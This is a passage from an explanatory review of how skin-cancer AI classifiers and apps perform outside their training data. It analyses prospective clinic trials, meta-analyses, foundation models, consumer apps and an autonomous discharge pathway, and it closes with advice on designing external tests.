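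The improvement is surprisingly large, since 450 cases are only about 1% of the number the model had already trained on. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference between versions could be luck. The score for random cases on patients' photographs is especially uncertain, with a plausible range of 70% to 83%.

In the fourth method, the team retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each disease. This worked at least as well as retraining the whole model and took far less computing. The earlier layers could apparently already extract enough from Stanford's photographs to recognise the diseases, and the model mainly needed to learn how to weigh that information.

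When also recalibrated, this version outperformed the dermatologists on photographs taken by clinicians and came within 3 points of them on those taken by patients. A hospital would still have to pay specialists to label its cases, and might have to repeat the work when its disease mix changed. That mix can change with the season, and the number of cases a primary care doctor refers can change for reasons unrelated to disease.

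### Multimodal models on patients' photographs

The disease mix in the training data of general-purpose multimodal models isn't known, so researchers can't correct for it, and their makers don't build these models for a particular clinic. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on SCIN, a set of photographs from people who responded to advertisements in web searches. All three models are low- or mid-priced, so the results probably understate what the best models could do.

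SCIN has no firm diagnoses to test against, only the opinions of dermatologists who saw the photographs. Dolphin and Knowles therefore left out each of a case's three dermatologists in turn, and measured how often that dermatologist and each model agreed with the other two. Each model could give only as many diagnoses as the left-out dermatologist had given. The table shows the results when the models received only photographs.

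| Measure | Left-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis matches one from either colleague | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis matches one from either colleague | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| First diagnosis matches the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Gemini did about as well as a dermatologist on the strictest measure and slightly worse on the others. But the dermatologists mostly disagreed with each other on the strictest measure. The test also used only 78 cases, so either figure could plausibly be off by up to ten points. Claude's scores are somewhat too low, because the researchers couldn't match about a tenth of its diagnoses to names on SCIN's list and counted those as wrong. The SCIN photographs and labels are also public, so the models may have been trained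 on them.

The test provides little evidence of how the model handles poor photographs. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 public cases, and the researchers used only the 318 in which all three considered the pictures good enough to judge. A service for the public would also receive cases like the other 398. The researchers then had to work out which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and managed this for 78 cases. These were harder than average, judging by the dermatologists' lower confidence.

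Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details raised Claude's scores on every measure and lowered Gemini's. With 78 cases, some of these changes may be due to chance. A clinic can't assume that more patient information will make a model more accurate.

The models' confidence ratings would be a poor basis for the disease-mix correction. The models rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5 instead of giving a probability for every disease. On the 318 cases, diagnoses rated 5 matched at least one dermatologist's 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The rating for a model's first diagnosis was nearly always about 4, whether the dermatologists found the case easy or hard. A clinic could instead describe its usual disease mix in the prompt, but Dolphin and Knowles didn't test whether a model would use that information correctly.

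## Tests in clinics and on everyday cases

Most of the tests so far used existing pictures, so the investigators were limited to what the original photographers had chosen to take and keep. In a prospective test, investigators enrol patients first and photograph every enrolled lesion under a protocol. Ideally, they also fix the program's threshold in advance and run the program before anyone knows the pathologist's diagnosis. Nobody can then drop a blurred picture because the program got it wrong, and the investigators can record the camera, the doctor and the reason for the biopsy.

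A protocol doesn't guarantee ordinary cases, though. The three main prospective studies consist largely of lesions that a doctor had already decided to remove.

### The 2020 competition winner in New York

In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested ADAE, the algorithm that won the 2020 ISIC competition. They enrolled 435 patients, 96% of them white, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's clinics in New York and New Jersey. The patients had 603 lesions that a dermatologist wanted to biopsy to rule out melanoma, and 95 were melanomas. Technologists took the dermoscopic pictures, mostly with one model of digital dermatoscope, the Canfield Veos DS3.

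The team used the threshold at which ADAE had flagged 95% of the melanomas in the competition's test images. In the clinic, it flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas (96.8%) and cleared 190 of the 508 other lesions (37.4%). At a higher threshold, ADAE had flagged 85% of the competition melanomas, but in the clinic it flagged only 73 of the 95 (77%).

ADAE's AUC fell from 0.949 on the competition's 10,982 test images to 0.857 in the clinic, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs almost tripled. But its AUC was only 0.854 on the competition lesions that had a pathologist's diagnosis, so it was no less accurate in the clinic when both sets contained only biopsied lesions.

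Nearly all melanomas have a pathology report, so restricting the competition images in this way must mainly remove benign lesions that doctors saw no need to biopsy. Many of these were probably easy to recognise. Others may have been easy because of their source, like the MoleMax pictures, nearly all of which show nevi. ADAE could use such cues because four of its 18 models receive the picture's original dimensions, along with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Drenkow's team found that these dimensions were among the best non-medical clues to malignancy in the 2019 ISIC images. The AUCs don't show how much of the 0.949 came from easy lesions and how much from their source. In the clinic, the extra information made no difference, since the other 14 models had an AUC of 0.860 without it.

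The study was prospective, but it wasn't external validation. Memorial Sloan Kettering was one of the six centres that supplied the competition's test images, and some of the 2019 training images also came from a source labelled MSK. ADAE had therefore probably trained on images from this hospital.

A paired test compared three dermoscopic images of each of 526 lesions. Two were taken with the lens touching the skin, one under polarised light and one under non-polarised light, and the third was taken without contact. The AUCs were 0.869, 0.865 and 0.857 respectively, and specificity at the fixed threshold was 40%, 37% and 34%. Sensitivity hardly changed. How the image was taken therefore had only a small effect, but all three kinds of image are common in specialist clinics, so the result provides little evidence about performance with an unfamiliar camera.

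The choice of lesions mattered far more. One dermatologist enrolled 389 lesions, of which about one in 17 was a melanoma, and ADAE cleared 45% of the benign ones. Another enrolled 56, of which about half were melanomas, and ADAE cleared none of the 27 that were not. Both dermatologists worked at the same hospital and used the same program and threshold. The second probably removed only lesions that looked very much like melanoma, though the two may also have seen different patients. ADAE cleared 60% of the non-melanomas on skin without visible sun damage, but only 33% on sun-damaged skin.

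The overall specificity of 37.4% therefore mostly reflects the first dermatologist's cases, which made up 366 of the 508 non-melanomas. Specificity also depends on the mix of non-melanoma lesions. ADAE flagged 45% of the nevi, 87% of the lentigines (flat brown spots) and all 22 of the basal and squamous cell carcinomas. Those carcinomas count as false alarms because the program's only task is to find melanoma.

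### The same program in eight German hospitals

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested ADAE on 1,910 lesions from 1,716 patients at eight German university hospitals. Doctors suspected that every lesion was melanoma and removed it, and a pathologist made the diagnosis. The hospitals used four combinations of camera and dermatoscope. A doctor took six pictures of each lesion, deliberately varying the angle, position and type of light. Doctors were told to avoid ink and other known artefacts, so the study can't show how well ADAE would work in a clinic that marks lesions before photographing them.

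The team used one hospital's images to choose a new threshold, then tested the program on 1,571 lesions from the other seven hospitals, including 653 melanomas. With one picture per lesion, the AUC was 0.898. Averaging the scores from all six pictures of each lesion raised it to 0.916. Young and colleagues had gained nothing by averaging scores from altered copies of a single picture, so new photographs may add information that rotations and brightness changes can't.

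The table collects the results for ADAE, including the one from Chiou's team.

| Test | Lesions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 competition, all test images | Biopsied and unbiopsied | 0.949 |
| 2020 competition, lesions with a pathologist's diagnosis | Biopsied | 0.854 |
| New York and New Jersey | Biopsied to rule out melanoma | 0.857 |
| Stanford and Cleveland (MIDAS) | Biopsied, of many kinds | 0.82 |
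| Germany, one picture per lesion | Removed as possible melanomas | 0.898 |
| Germany, six pictures per lesion | Removed as possible melanomas | 0.916 |

The program's accuracy in Germany was lower than in the first row but somewhat higher than in the second, which is the fairer baseline, even though the German hospitals were new to the program.

The German melanomas may have been easier to recognise. On lesions up to 6 mm across, ADAE's AUC was 0.802 in Germany, similar to the 0.821 in New York for lesions of 3 to 6 mm. On larger lesions, it was 0.917 in Germany but 0.820 in New York. The New York melanomas were at an early stage, with about half confined to the top layer of the skin and only two at least 1 mm thick. The German set included 57 nodular melanomas, a type that tends to be thick by the time a doctor sees it. The German figures by size also use six pictures per lesion, but that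 probably accounts for only about 0.02 of the difference in AUC.

The cameras seem to have made little difference. The AUCs for the three equipment combinations in the test set were 0.903, 0.912 and 0.943, and the study found no significant association between the equipment and the program's accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the paired pictures from New York, because each combination was used on different patients.

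ADAE was less accurate at one hospital, where its AUC was 0.775 on 66 lesions, compared with 0.921 at the other six hospitals combined. It cleared only 9 of the 27 benign lesions there (33%), compared with 68% elsewhere. Heinlein and colleagues point out that this hospital had older patients, larger lesions and more unpigmented lesions (10.6%, compared with 2.1% elsewhere). But the hospital had only seven unpigmented lesions, too few to explain the whole gap in benign lesions cleared. Even if all seven were benign and ADAE flagged every one, it would have cleared only 9 of the other 20 (45%).

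The doctors at that hospital also cleared fewer benign lesions than those at any other hospital, but they recognised the largest share of melanomas. Their balanced accuracy of 75.8% was typical for the study, which suggests that they were more cautious rather than that the lesions were much harder to diagnose. Something in the cases or images may have affected ADAE in particular. ADAE's result there may also be due to chance, since this was the smallest of the seven hospitals and the true AUC could plausibly be between 0.66 and 0.88.

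Across the seven hospitals, ADAE recognised 92.2% of the melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 67.3% of the other lesions. The doctors who examined the patients recognised 73.4% and correctly ruled out 82.8%. The study reports a higher balanced accuracy for ADAE, 79.8% against 78.1%, with a p-value that has 144 zeros after the decimal point. That p-value appears to come from treating 1,000 random resamplings of the same lesions as 1,000 separate observations, so more resampling would lower it even with no new patients. The plausible ranges for the two balanced accuracies overlap, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

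### Two algorithms on the same phone

Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (2023), tested two algorithms on the same lesions. Both algorithms sorted lesions into seven diagnoses. One had won the 2018 ISIC competition, and the other was newer. The researchers photographed the lesions with a phone and a simple optical attachment at specialist centres in Australia and Austria. The main test had 172 suspicious pigmented lesions from 124 patients. All the lesions were already due for removal or biopsy, and 84 were malignant.

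Matin and Dinnes (2023), in *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence*, give the number of correct diagnoses and note that the trial left out unpigmented lesions, lesions of 3 mm or less, and patients with darker skin.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct out of 172 |
|---|---|
| Newer algorithm | 127 (74%) |
| Specialists | 125 (73%) |
| 2018 competition winner | 105 (61%) |
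| Doctors in training | 90 (52%) |

The newer algorithm matched the specialists in overall accuracy but missed more melanomas. It recognised 28 of the 55 melanomas, six fewer than the specialists did. It made up for this on nevi, recognising 64 of the 73, ten more than the specialists. Missing a melanoma is a much worse mistake than doing a needless biopsy, so equal accuracy doesn't mean the two are equally safe.

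Both algorithms classified the same lesions, so the 22-lesion gap must come from differences between the algorithms, including how well each one's training prepared it for phone pictures. MetaOptima, the company behind both algorithms, sponsored the trial and helped pay for it.

The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *The assessment of experimental artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms*, reports an earlier online study in which doctors judged pictures. For every 30 lesions, the best algorithm got about seven more right than the experts, a lead of 23 percentage points. In the clinic, the competition winner was 12 points behind the specialists. If it was also the best algorithm in the online study, its position relative to specialists worsened by about 35 points. Some of that is probably a real loss of accuracy, but the doctors may also have improved considerably because they were examining patients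 instead of judging pictures.

A second part of the trial came closer to everyday practice. It covered 5,696 pigmented lesions from all over the bodies of 66 high-risk patients, and nobody had picked out most of these lesions as suspicious. The algorithms chose whether to dismiss, monitor or biopsy each lesion, and the best one was right about half a percentage point less often than the specialists. Only 18 of the lesions were malignant, so a program that dismissed every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time, and there were too few cancers to compare detection rates.

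### Eleven prospective studies together

The main evidence against a general failure in clinics is a meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, which found 11 prospective studies of dermoscopy for melanoma. The AI programs had an average sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists (the paper also gives the latter figure as 75.3%).

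These averages are uncertain. The programs' true average sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Only five of the studies supplied results for AI, and four of the ten results came from a single study of a commercial product. The averages exclude ADAE's German results because the team took the pictures prospectively but ran the program on them later.

The effect of those four results can be roughly estimated. The lowest AI sensitivity in the meta-analysis, 16.4%, equals 9 of the 55 melanomas in the phone trial, so it very probably belongs to the 2018 competition winner. If it does, and if the pooled figure is a simple average of the ten results, the commercial product's four results must average about 98% and the other six about 69%. Without that product, the programs would have been less sensitive than the dermatologists.

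In all three studies where AI and dermatologists judged the same lesions, the programs had lower sensitivity and higher specificity. This difference may come from the threshold for diagnosis as much as from skill. According to the meta-analysis, the phone trial's two algorithms had specificities of 94.0% and 98.3% for melanoma, so both had a high threshold for diagnosing it. Melanomas made up 32% of the lesions in that trial but only 11% of HAM10000, on which the 2018 competition was based. An algorithm trained on data with few melanomas would miss many in this trial, and adjusting its probabilities for the trial's mix of diseases might allow it to detect some of them.

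### When doctors choose the cases

Nine of the 11 studies included only pigmented lesions, moles and similar growths, or lesions already suspected of being melanoma. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect this to make sensitivity look higher, and specificity lower, than they would be in routine practice. In an invented example of how this happens, doctors examine 1,000 lesions, including 20 melanomas, and remove 100 of the lesions.

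| Lesions | Melanomas | Melanomas the program flags | Benign lesions | Benign lesions the program clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 18 | 16 | 82 | 49 |
| Left in place | 2 | 1 | 898 | 853 |
| All | 20 | 17 | 980 | 902 |

A study of only the removed lesions would report a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 60%. Across all the lesions, the program's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 92%, but its warnings are less reliable. Melanomas make up a third of the flagged lesions that the doctors removed, but less than a fifth of all flagged lesions, because the program also flags 45 ordinary lesions that the doctors left alone. A study of only removed lesions can't count those 45 false alarms or the melanoma that both the doctors and the program missed.

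This kind of selection also distorts the comparison with doctors, because it leaves out the many benign lesions that dermatologists correctly dismissed. In New York, the dermatologists' own estimates of the chance of melanoma had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.857 for ADAE. But the dermatologists had already used much of their skill in deciding what to biopsy, while ADAE had no part in that decision. On the other hand, leaving out the melanomas that dermatologists overlooked makes them look better than they are.

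Case selection can greatly affect dermatologists' scores. A 2008 meta-analysis put their sensitivity at 87% and their specificity at 91%, well above the newer figures. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the older studies often including more obvious melanomas and more plainly benign lesions. Dermatologists have presumably not become much less skilled since then, so the drop of about 16 points in specificity need not mean that they have lost skill. The same caution applies when a program's specificity is lower in a clinic than on archived images.

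Newer reviews still draw on similar cases. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, another 2026 meta-analysis, includes only studies of pigmented, mole-like or suspicious lesions.

### A foundation model on difficult cases

Most of the programs in the prospective trials are several years old. Anriot, Yan and colleagues tested newer ones in *Limits of artificial intelligence models for skin cancer diagnosis in realistic settings* (*JAMA Dermatology*, June 2026). They compared 652 doctors with an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model. Developers train a foundation model on a large and varied collection of data, then adapt it to particular tasks.

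According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the test had 1,117 cases, each with at least one clinical image, one dermoscopic image and details of the patient and the lesion's history. The team kept the uneven picture quality of everyday practice and deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions. The pictures may therefore resemble those of an ordinary clinic, but rare and difficult lesions probably make up a larger share of the test than of a clinic's cases.

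The doctors and programs chose among nine diagnoses.

| Reader or program | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm with clinical images and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Doctors with less than 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| Doctors with more than 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* gives 68.2% for doctors with less than three years' experience, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 65.9% for all doctors. If that group included the beginners, and doctors with more experience did at least as well, the overall average would be at least 68.2%. The 68.2% therefore probably refers to doctors with one to three years of experience. In that case, beginners must have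 taken at least a quarter of the tests to bring the average down to 65.9%.

The image-only version of PanDerm was 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the older network at naming the disease on the same cases, and only two points less accurate than the most experienced doctors. That two-point gap was statistically significant in the study's analysis, but a different set of 1,117 similar cases could have moved the model's score by two or three points either way. Adding clinical images and patient details lowered the model's accuracy by six points. The extra information may have interfered with its diagnoses, or its training may not have prepared it to combine the three kinds of input.

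The image-only version was better at separating malignant from benign lesions than at naming the disease. Its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the doctors' combined judgment. At its threshold, it correctly classified 94% of the benign lesions as benign and had a balanced accuracy of 82%, so it must have flagged about 70% of the malignant ones. The most experienced doctors flagged more. The model could probably catch more cancers at a lower threshold, but it would also raise more false alarms.

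The phone trial and this study suggest that newer programs can do considerably better than older ones on difficult cases. They don't establish that newer programs lose less accuracy in a new setting. If the older network had scored 75% on an archive and the foundation model 90%, each would have lost about 18 points on these cases. The newer program would then be more accurate on both sets of cases but no more robust. Measuring which program loses less accuracy would require running both on comparable cases from the archive and the new setting.

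### Why a tie with doctors can hide a loss

Measuring how much accuracy a program loses in a new setting requires its scores from both settings. Comparisons with doctors are usually made in only one, so they can't show a loss. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 85% of lesions from archive pictures, and doctors given only the same pictures diagnose 70%. In a clinic, where the doctors can also examine the patient, both get 73%. A study done only in the clinic would show that the program matches doctors, but not that its accuracy is 12 points lower than in the archive.

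The opposite mistake is also possible. A program might keep its accuracy in a clinic but lose its lead over doctors because they can now feel the lesion and ask whether it has changed.

How a model compares with doctors also depends on which doctors take part. In Anriot's study, the image-only model scored 72.2%, which was 13 points above the beginners and two points below the most experienced doctors.

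## Phone cameras: consumer apps and products tied to one device

In the prospective trials, hospital staff took the pictures with equipment the investigators had chosen. Users of a consumer app take photographs with whatever phone they own, in any light and at any distance, of a lesion that a doctor may never have seen. A developer can accept all of these photographs and rely on the program to handle the variation, or tie the program to one phone and one lens and have it reject pictures that fail a quality check.

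### Ten apps on the same lesions

Elizabeth Zhang, Murad Alam and colleagues tested ten skin-cancer apps in a December 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (HealthDay, 2026). They used two clinical images from each of 193 patients, each with one lesion that a pathologist had diagnosed. Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt?* reports that 83 of the lesions were cancers or precancers, including 20 melanomas, and 110 were benign. The researchers had found 16 apps, but six had disappeared by April 2026.

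The apps flagged between 35 and 80 of the 83 cancers and precancers, a sensitivity of 42.2% to 96.4%. Specificity ranged from 0.0% to 80.0%. The researchers had set their own standard of at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Two apps met the sensitivity requirement and one met the specificity requirement, but none met both.

Every app was tested on the same lesions, so differences between patients or cameras can't explain the wide range. Different thresholds explain some of it. But the app with 0.0% specificity flagged all 110 benign lesions and still missed at least three cancers or precancers, because no app found more than 80. It would have done better by flagging every picture. (The team may have counted pictures that an app couldn't process as misses, which would make this less strange.)

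One app found none of the 20 melanomas. Two found all of them, with specificities of 13.9% and 14.5%, which correspond to clearing 24 and 25 of the 173 lesions that weren't melanomas. Those 173 include 63 other cancers and precancers that an app is right to flag, so the specificities slightly understate the apps' performance. But even if every lesion the two apps cleared was benign, they cleared less than a quarter of the benign lesions.

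The 90% and 80% requirements are hard to meet for lesions that doctors chose to biopsy. Even the dermatologists who examined the MIDAS patients fell short of 90% sensitivity on such lesions. However, most of the photographs in the app study came from clinics, and darker skin was under-represented. People who photograph themselves at home might get worse results. In Beirut, even dermatologists were less accurate when they used photographs that patients had taken unaided.

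### Why these scores can't show a loss

An app that finds only 60% of the cancers in such a test may have lost accuracy on new pictures, or it may have been inaccurate from the start. More varied training images might help in the first case, but the second may call for better labels or a better network. A tester needs the app's earlier score on comparable cases, and preferably its training data, to tell which problem it has.

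Only 20% of the dermatology apps in a European review were linked to research indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026). The review also covered apps for education and remote appointments, so the share for cancer apps may differ. HCPLive's *Study Compares Artificial Intelligence Smartphone Applications for Skin Cancer* reports that in an earlier comparison of skin-cancer apps, only one disclosed even the type of algorithm it used.

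DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses* gives the SkinVision app a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%, based on two studies with 252 lesions in which clinicians chose the lesions and took the pictures. Zhang's team didn't test SkinVision, but they did test Model Dermatol, which appears to be the app version of the Korean classifier with the long record of tests. A before-and-after comparison might be possible for Model Dermatol, but only with the same version, a comparable threshold and similar cases. Its results in Korea wouldn't be a suitable baseline, because most of the benign cases there were conditions such as acne and eczema.

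The developers of Model Dermatol and two other tested apps told the *Washington Post* that their products aren't meant to diagnose skin cancer, Berliner Zeitung reports, although one of the three has "Skin Cancer ID" in its name.

It is also hard to tell whether apps have improved. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* gives an average accuracy of 59% for the apps its doctors tested in a 2022 study. Accuracy depends on the share of cancers among the test pictures, so this figure can't be compared with the 2026 sensitivities and specificities.

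A randomised trial can show whether an app helps its users, whatever its accuracy. In a Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people with the same health insurance plan, some got free access to an AI app. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that over a year, those with access were no more likely than the control group to receive a skin cancer diagnosis, but more likely to see a doctor about a benign lesion. This is what one would expect from an app that raises many false alarms.

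### From dermoscopic images to phone photographs

Researchers who train their own networks can measure any drop in accuracy because they know the scores in both the original setting and the new one. Several have used PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of clinical images taken with various phones, as the new setting.

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on HAM10000 and Derm7pt, a set of images from the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*. The program sorted lesions into four classes, using the picture and details about the patient. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, fell from 74.3% on images from the training sources to 54.9% on phone photographs. Five training runs gave similar results.

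The AUC held up comparatively well, so the program could apparently still rank the lesions fairly accurately. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the disease mix. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an F1 of 0.86 where half of the lesions are malignant and 0.32 where 5% are. Part of the 19-point fall in F1 may therefore come from a different disease mix or from thresholds that no longer suited the pictures.

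The model's confidence scores became less accurate on the phone photographs. When Shakir and colleagues had it refer uncertain cases to a specialist, it also answered a smaller share of those photographs. Referring more cases takes up clinic time, but it is safer than having the model answer every case. The patient details contributed considerably to the model's score on phone photographs, so an app that uses only a picture would probably do worse.

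Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and tested them on two outside collections without further training. Derm7pt also contains dermoscopic images, but from a different source. PAD-UFES-20 differs in both source and image type, because it contains phone photographs. If a network lost much more accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 than on Derm7pt, the phone might seem to be the cause.

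The cases in Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20 differ too much to isolate the effect of the camera. Among the lesions the team selected, 29% of those from Derm7pt were malignant, compared with 71% of those from PAD-UFES-20. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of malignant lesions, but it does depend on which diseases are in the benign and malignant groups. The team counted actinic keratoses as benign, although they are precancers and can resemble early squamous cell carcinoma. This makes the PAD-UFES-20 task harder regardless of the camera.

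The internal test was unusually strict. The team removed duplicates and patients with several pictures, which cut the collection from about 70,000 images to 35,884, and balanced the test set for age or sex. The networks' internal AUC was only about 0.79 to 0.85, well below the 0.950 of the ISIC network in the Danish study. A score that depends less on repeated pictures and the patient's age has less room to fall in a new setting. Raumanns and colleagues still found that moving to the outside collections notably affected performance and changed which patients the networks performed best on.

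### From one phone collection to another

Accuracy can drop just as much when both collections come from phones in the same country. Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, describe an app for taking standardised pictures during consultations at a public university hospital in Brazil. Doctors leave the skin unmarked and hold the phone about 5 cm away, and on-screen guides help them centre the lesion. A small network on the phone then checks for blur, poor exposure and compression damage, and prompts a retake if it finds any. The app also records the phone's model.

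The team trained five network designs and two combinations of them to distinguish six diagnoses, using different sets of images. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training images | On PAD-UFES-20 | On DermAI | On DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| PAD-UFES-20 without low-quality images | 78.2% | 52.0% | 15.8% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |
| DermAI and filtered PAD-UFES-20 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 57.0% |
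| All three collections, unfiltered | 79.7% | 79.6% | 77.8% |

Networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 lost 25 points on the DermAI pictures. A hospital therefore cannot judge from the description "phone photograph" alone whether a program will work on its pictures. On DDI, the same networks did no better than random guessing among six diagnoses. Differences in the disease mix probably contributed to both drops.

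Bezerra and colleagues emphasise image quality, but their results offer little support for quality filtering alone. Removing low-quality images from the training set raised accuracy by 2 points on DermAI and lowered it by 1 point on DDI. Adding images from the new setting helped far more. DDI images raised accuracy on DDI from 57.0% to 77.8%, although the paper says these images didn't improve performance.

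The networks trained on DermAI scored 71.8% on PAD-UFES-20, which seems to show better transfer, but the abstract mentions fine-tuning with local data. If those networks had first trained on PAD-UFES-20, the 71.8% doesn't measure transfer. The 80.4% on DermAI's own pictures may also be too high, because the paper doesn't describe keeping all pictures of a lesion on the same side of the train-test split. It reports 3,401 images of 200 lesions, an average of 17 per lesion, though the 200 may be a mistake, since the figures by diagnosis don't add up either. Brazil's science ministry supported the project.

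### One phone and one lens

DERM+ is a medical device that analyses dermoscopic images taken with a phone. In a study reported by HealthDay (2026), Helen Marsden and colleagues tested it only on images taken with an iPhone 11 and a DL200HR lens attachment. Marsden works for Skin Analytics, a London company, so the study has a commercial tie. She presented the results at a dermatology conference in March 2026.

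Tying a product to one device can help in two ways. First, pictures taken in the clinic resemble those the developers used to set the threshold, so a new scale bar or a different colour balance can't suddenly raise or lower every score. Second, if all the training pictures also came from that device, the program can't use the device as a clue to the diagnosis, because it is the same for cancers and moles. Training on a mixed archive doesn't bring this second benefit, because the program might have learned that pictures from one device are nearly always benign, as the ISIC algorithms may have done with the MoleMax.

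The study enrolled patients with at least one lesion that a doctor had selected for biopsy. It had pictures of 1,074 lesions taken with the chosen phone and lens, and 992 passed the device's suitability check. Of these, 513 were malignant.

| Lesions that passed the check | Result for DERM+ |
|---|---|
| Melanoma (126) | 93.7% flagged, or 118 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (102) | 100% flagged |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 99.2% flagged |
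| Benign (479) | 24.4% cleared, or 117 |

These results exclude the 82 lesions that failed the check. If melanomas were as common among them as among the others, about ten of them were melanomas, and DERM+ would have found 118 of about 136 melanomas, or 87%. A rejected picture does no harm if someone takes a better one or a doctor examines the lesion, but a clinic needs to know how often that will be necessary.

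A suitability check also can't detect everything that makes a picture unfamiliar. A sharp, well-lit photograph may have a pink tint or show a disease the program wasn't trained on. The Korean classifier's quality filter, for example, would have recovered little of the accuracy lost on the Reddit images.

The specificity of 24.4% seems very low, but at least some of that is due to case selection, because the study left out the ordinary moles that doctors saw no need to biopsy. If doctors biopsied one in ten benign lesions and the program correctly classified 80% of the rest as benign, its specificity across all benign lesions would be about 74%. The 80% is invented, and finding the real figure would require a study that includes lesions that weren't biopsied. Selection doesn't fully determine the result, since ADAE's specificity on biopsied lesions was far higher in Germany than in MIDAS.

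No such assumption is needed for patients like those in the study. If doctors had cancelled the biopsy of every lesion that DERM+ cleared, they would have avoided 117 unnecessary biopsies but missed eight melanomas and a few basal cell carcinomas.

These results don't show how much using a single device contributed, because they include no other device for comparison. Running DERM+ on photos of the same lesions taken with another phone would measure this directly. The company will need such tests anyway, because the iPhone 11 dates from 2019 and hospitals won't be able to buy it indefinitely. Using one phone model also doesn't prevent accuracy loss from changes in patients, diseases or referral habits.

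### Discharging patients without a doctor

A high-sensitivity program can be useful if it clears enough of the lesions that aren't cancer. At a conference in Vienna in autumn 2026, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results from two UK hospitals that let an AI device discharge patients on its own. According to HealthDay (2026), the pathway covered 8,391 patients with urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. The system first confirmed that a picture was dermoscopic and checked its quality, then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. If the result was benign, the patient could go home without a clinician reviewing the case. A dermatologist assessed high-risk cases from the pictures. Eighty-six percent of patients consented to autonomous decisions.

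| Share of patients | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Actually discharged by AI, after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Discharged by the remote dermatologist | 24% | 25% |

If these are all shares of the same total, the dermatologists discharged about a third of the patients the AI didn't. The AI was therefore cautious, as it should be when no doctor checks its discharges. The hospitals estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with ordinary appointments.

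The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, compared with 43% for patients seen face to face. The lower rate could mean fewer unnecessary biopsies, but the face-to-face patients may also have had more worrying lesions. There is no indication in the report that the hospitals assigned patients to the pathways at random.

Safety is harder to judge than time saved. Thomas and colleagues found that missed cancers were rare and identified no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". But a patient discharged by the AI will usually have no biopsy, so the hospital learns of a missed melanoma only if the patient comes back or another clinic reports it. The AI discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 people. If it was wrong about one in 500, it missed four or five cancers, and a slow-growing one might not be detected for years. Linking the discharged patients to a cancer registry after several years would give a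 much better count of missed cancers.

A grant from La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, paid for part of the study.

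## How to design an external test that can explain a drop

So much changed at once between the Korean hospitals and the Reddit forum that no later analysis could fully explain the Korean classifier's lower scores. Investigators can explain a drop better if they plan the external test before anyone takes a picture. Much of what they need comes from early decisions and simple records, which take little effort at the time but are hard or impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

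### Before the first picture

The plan should first state who will use the program, on which lesions, with what equipment, and what will happen after each answer. For example, general practitioners might photograph any pigmented lesion that worries a patient, using a phone with a dermoscopic lens, and refer the patient if the program flags it. "Skin cancer detection" is too vague a description because it would also fit a test on biopsied lesions at a specialist hospital.

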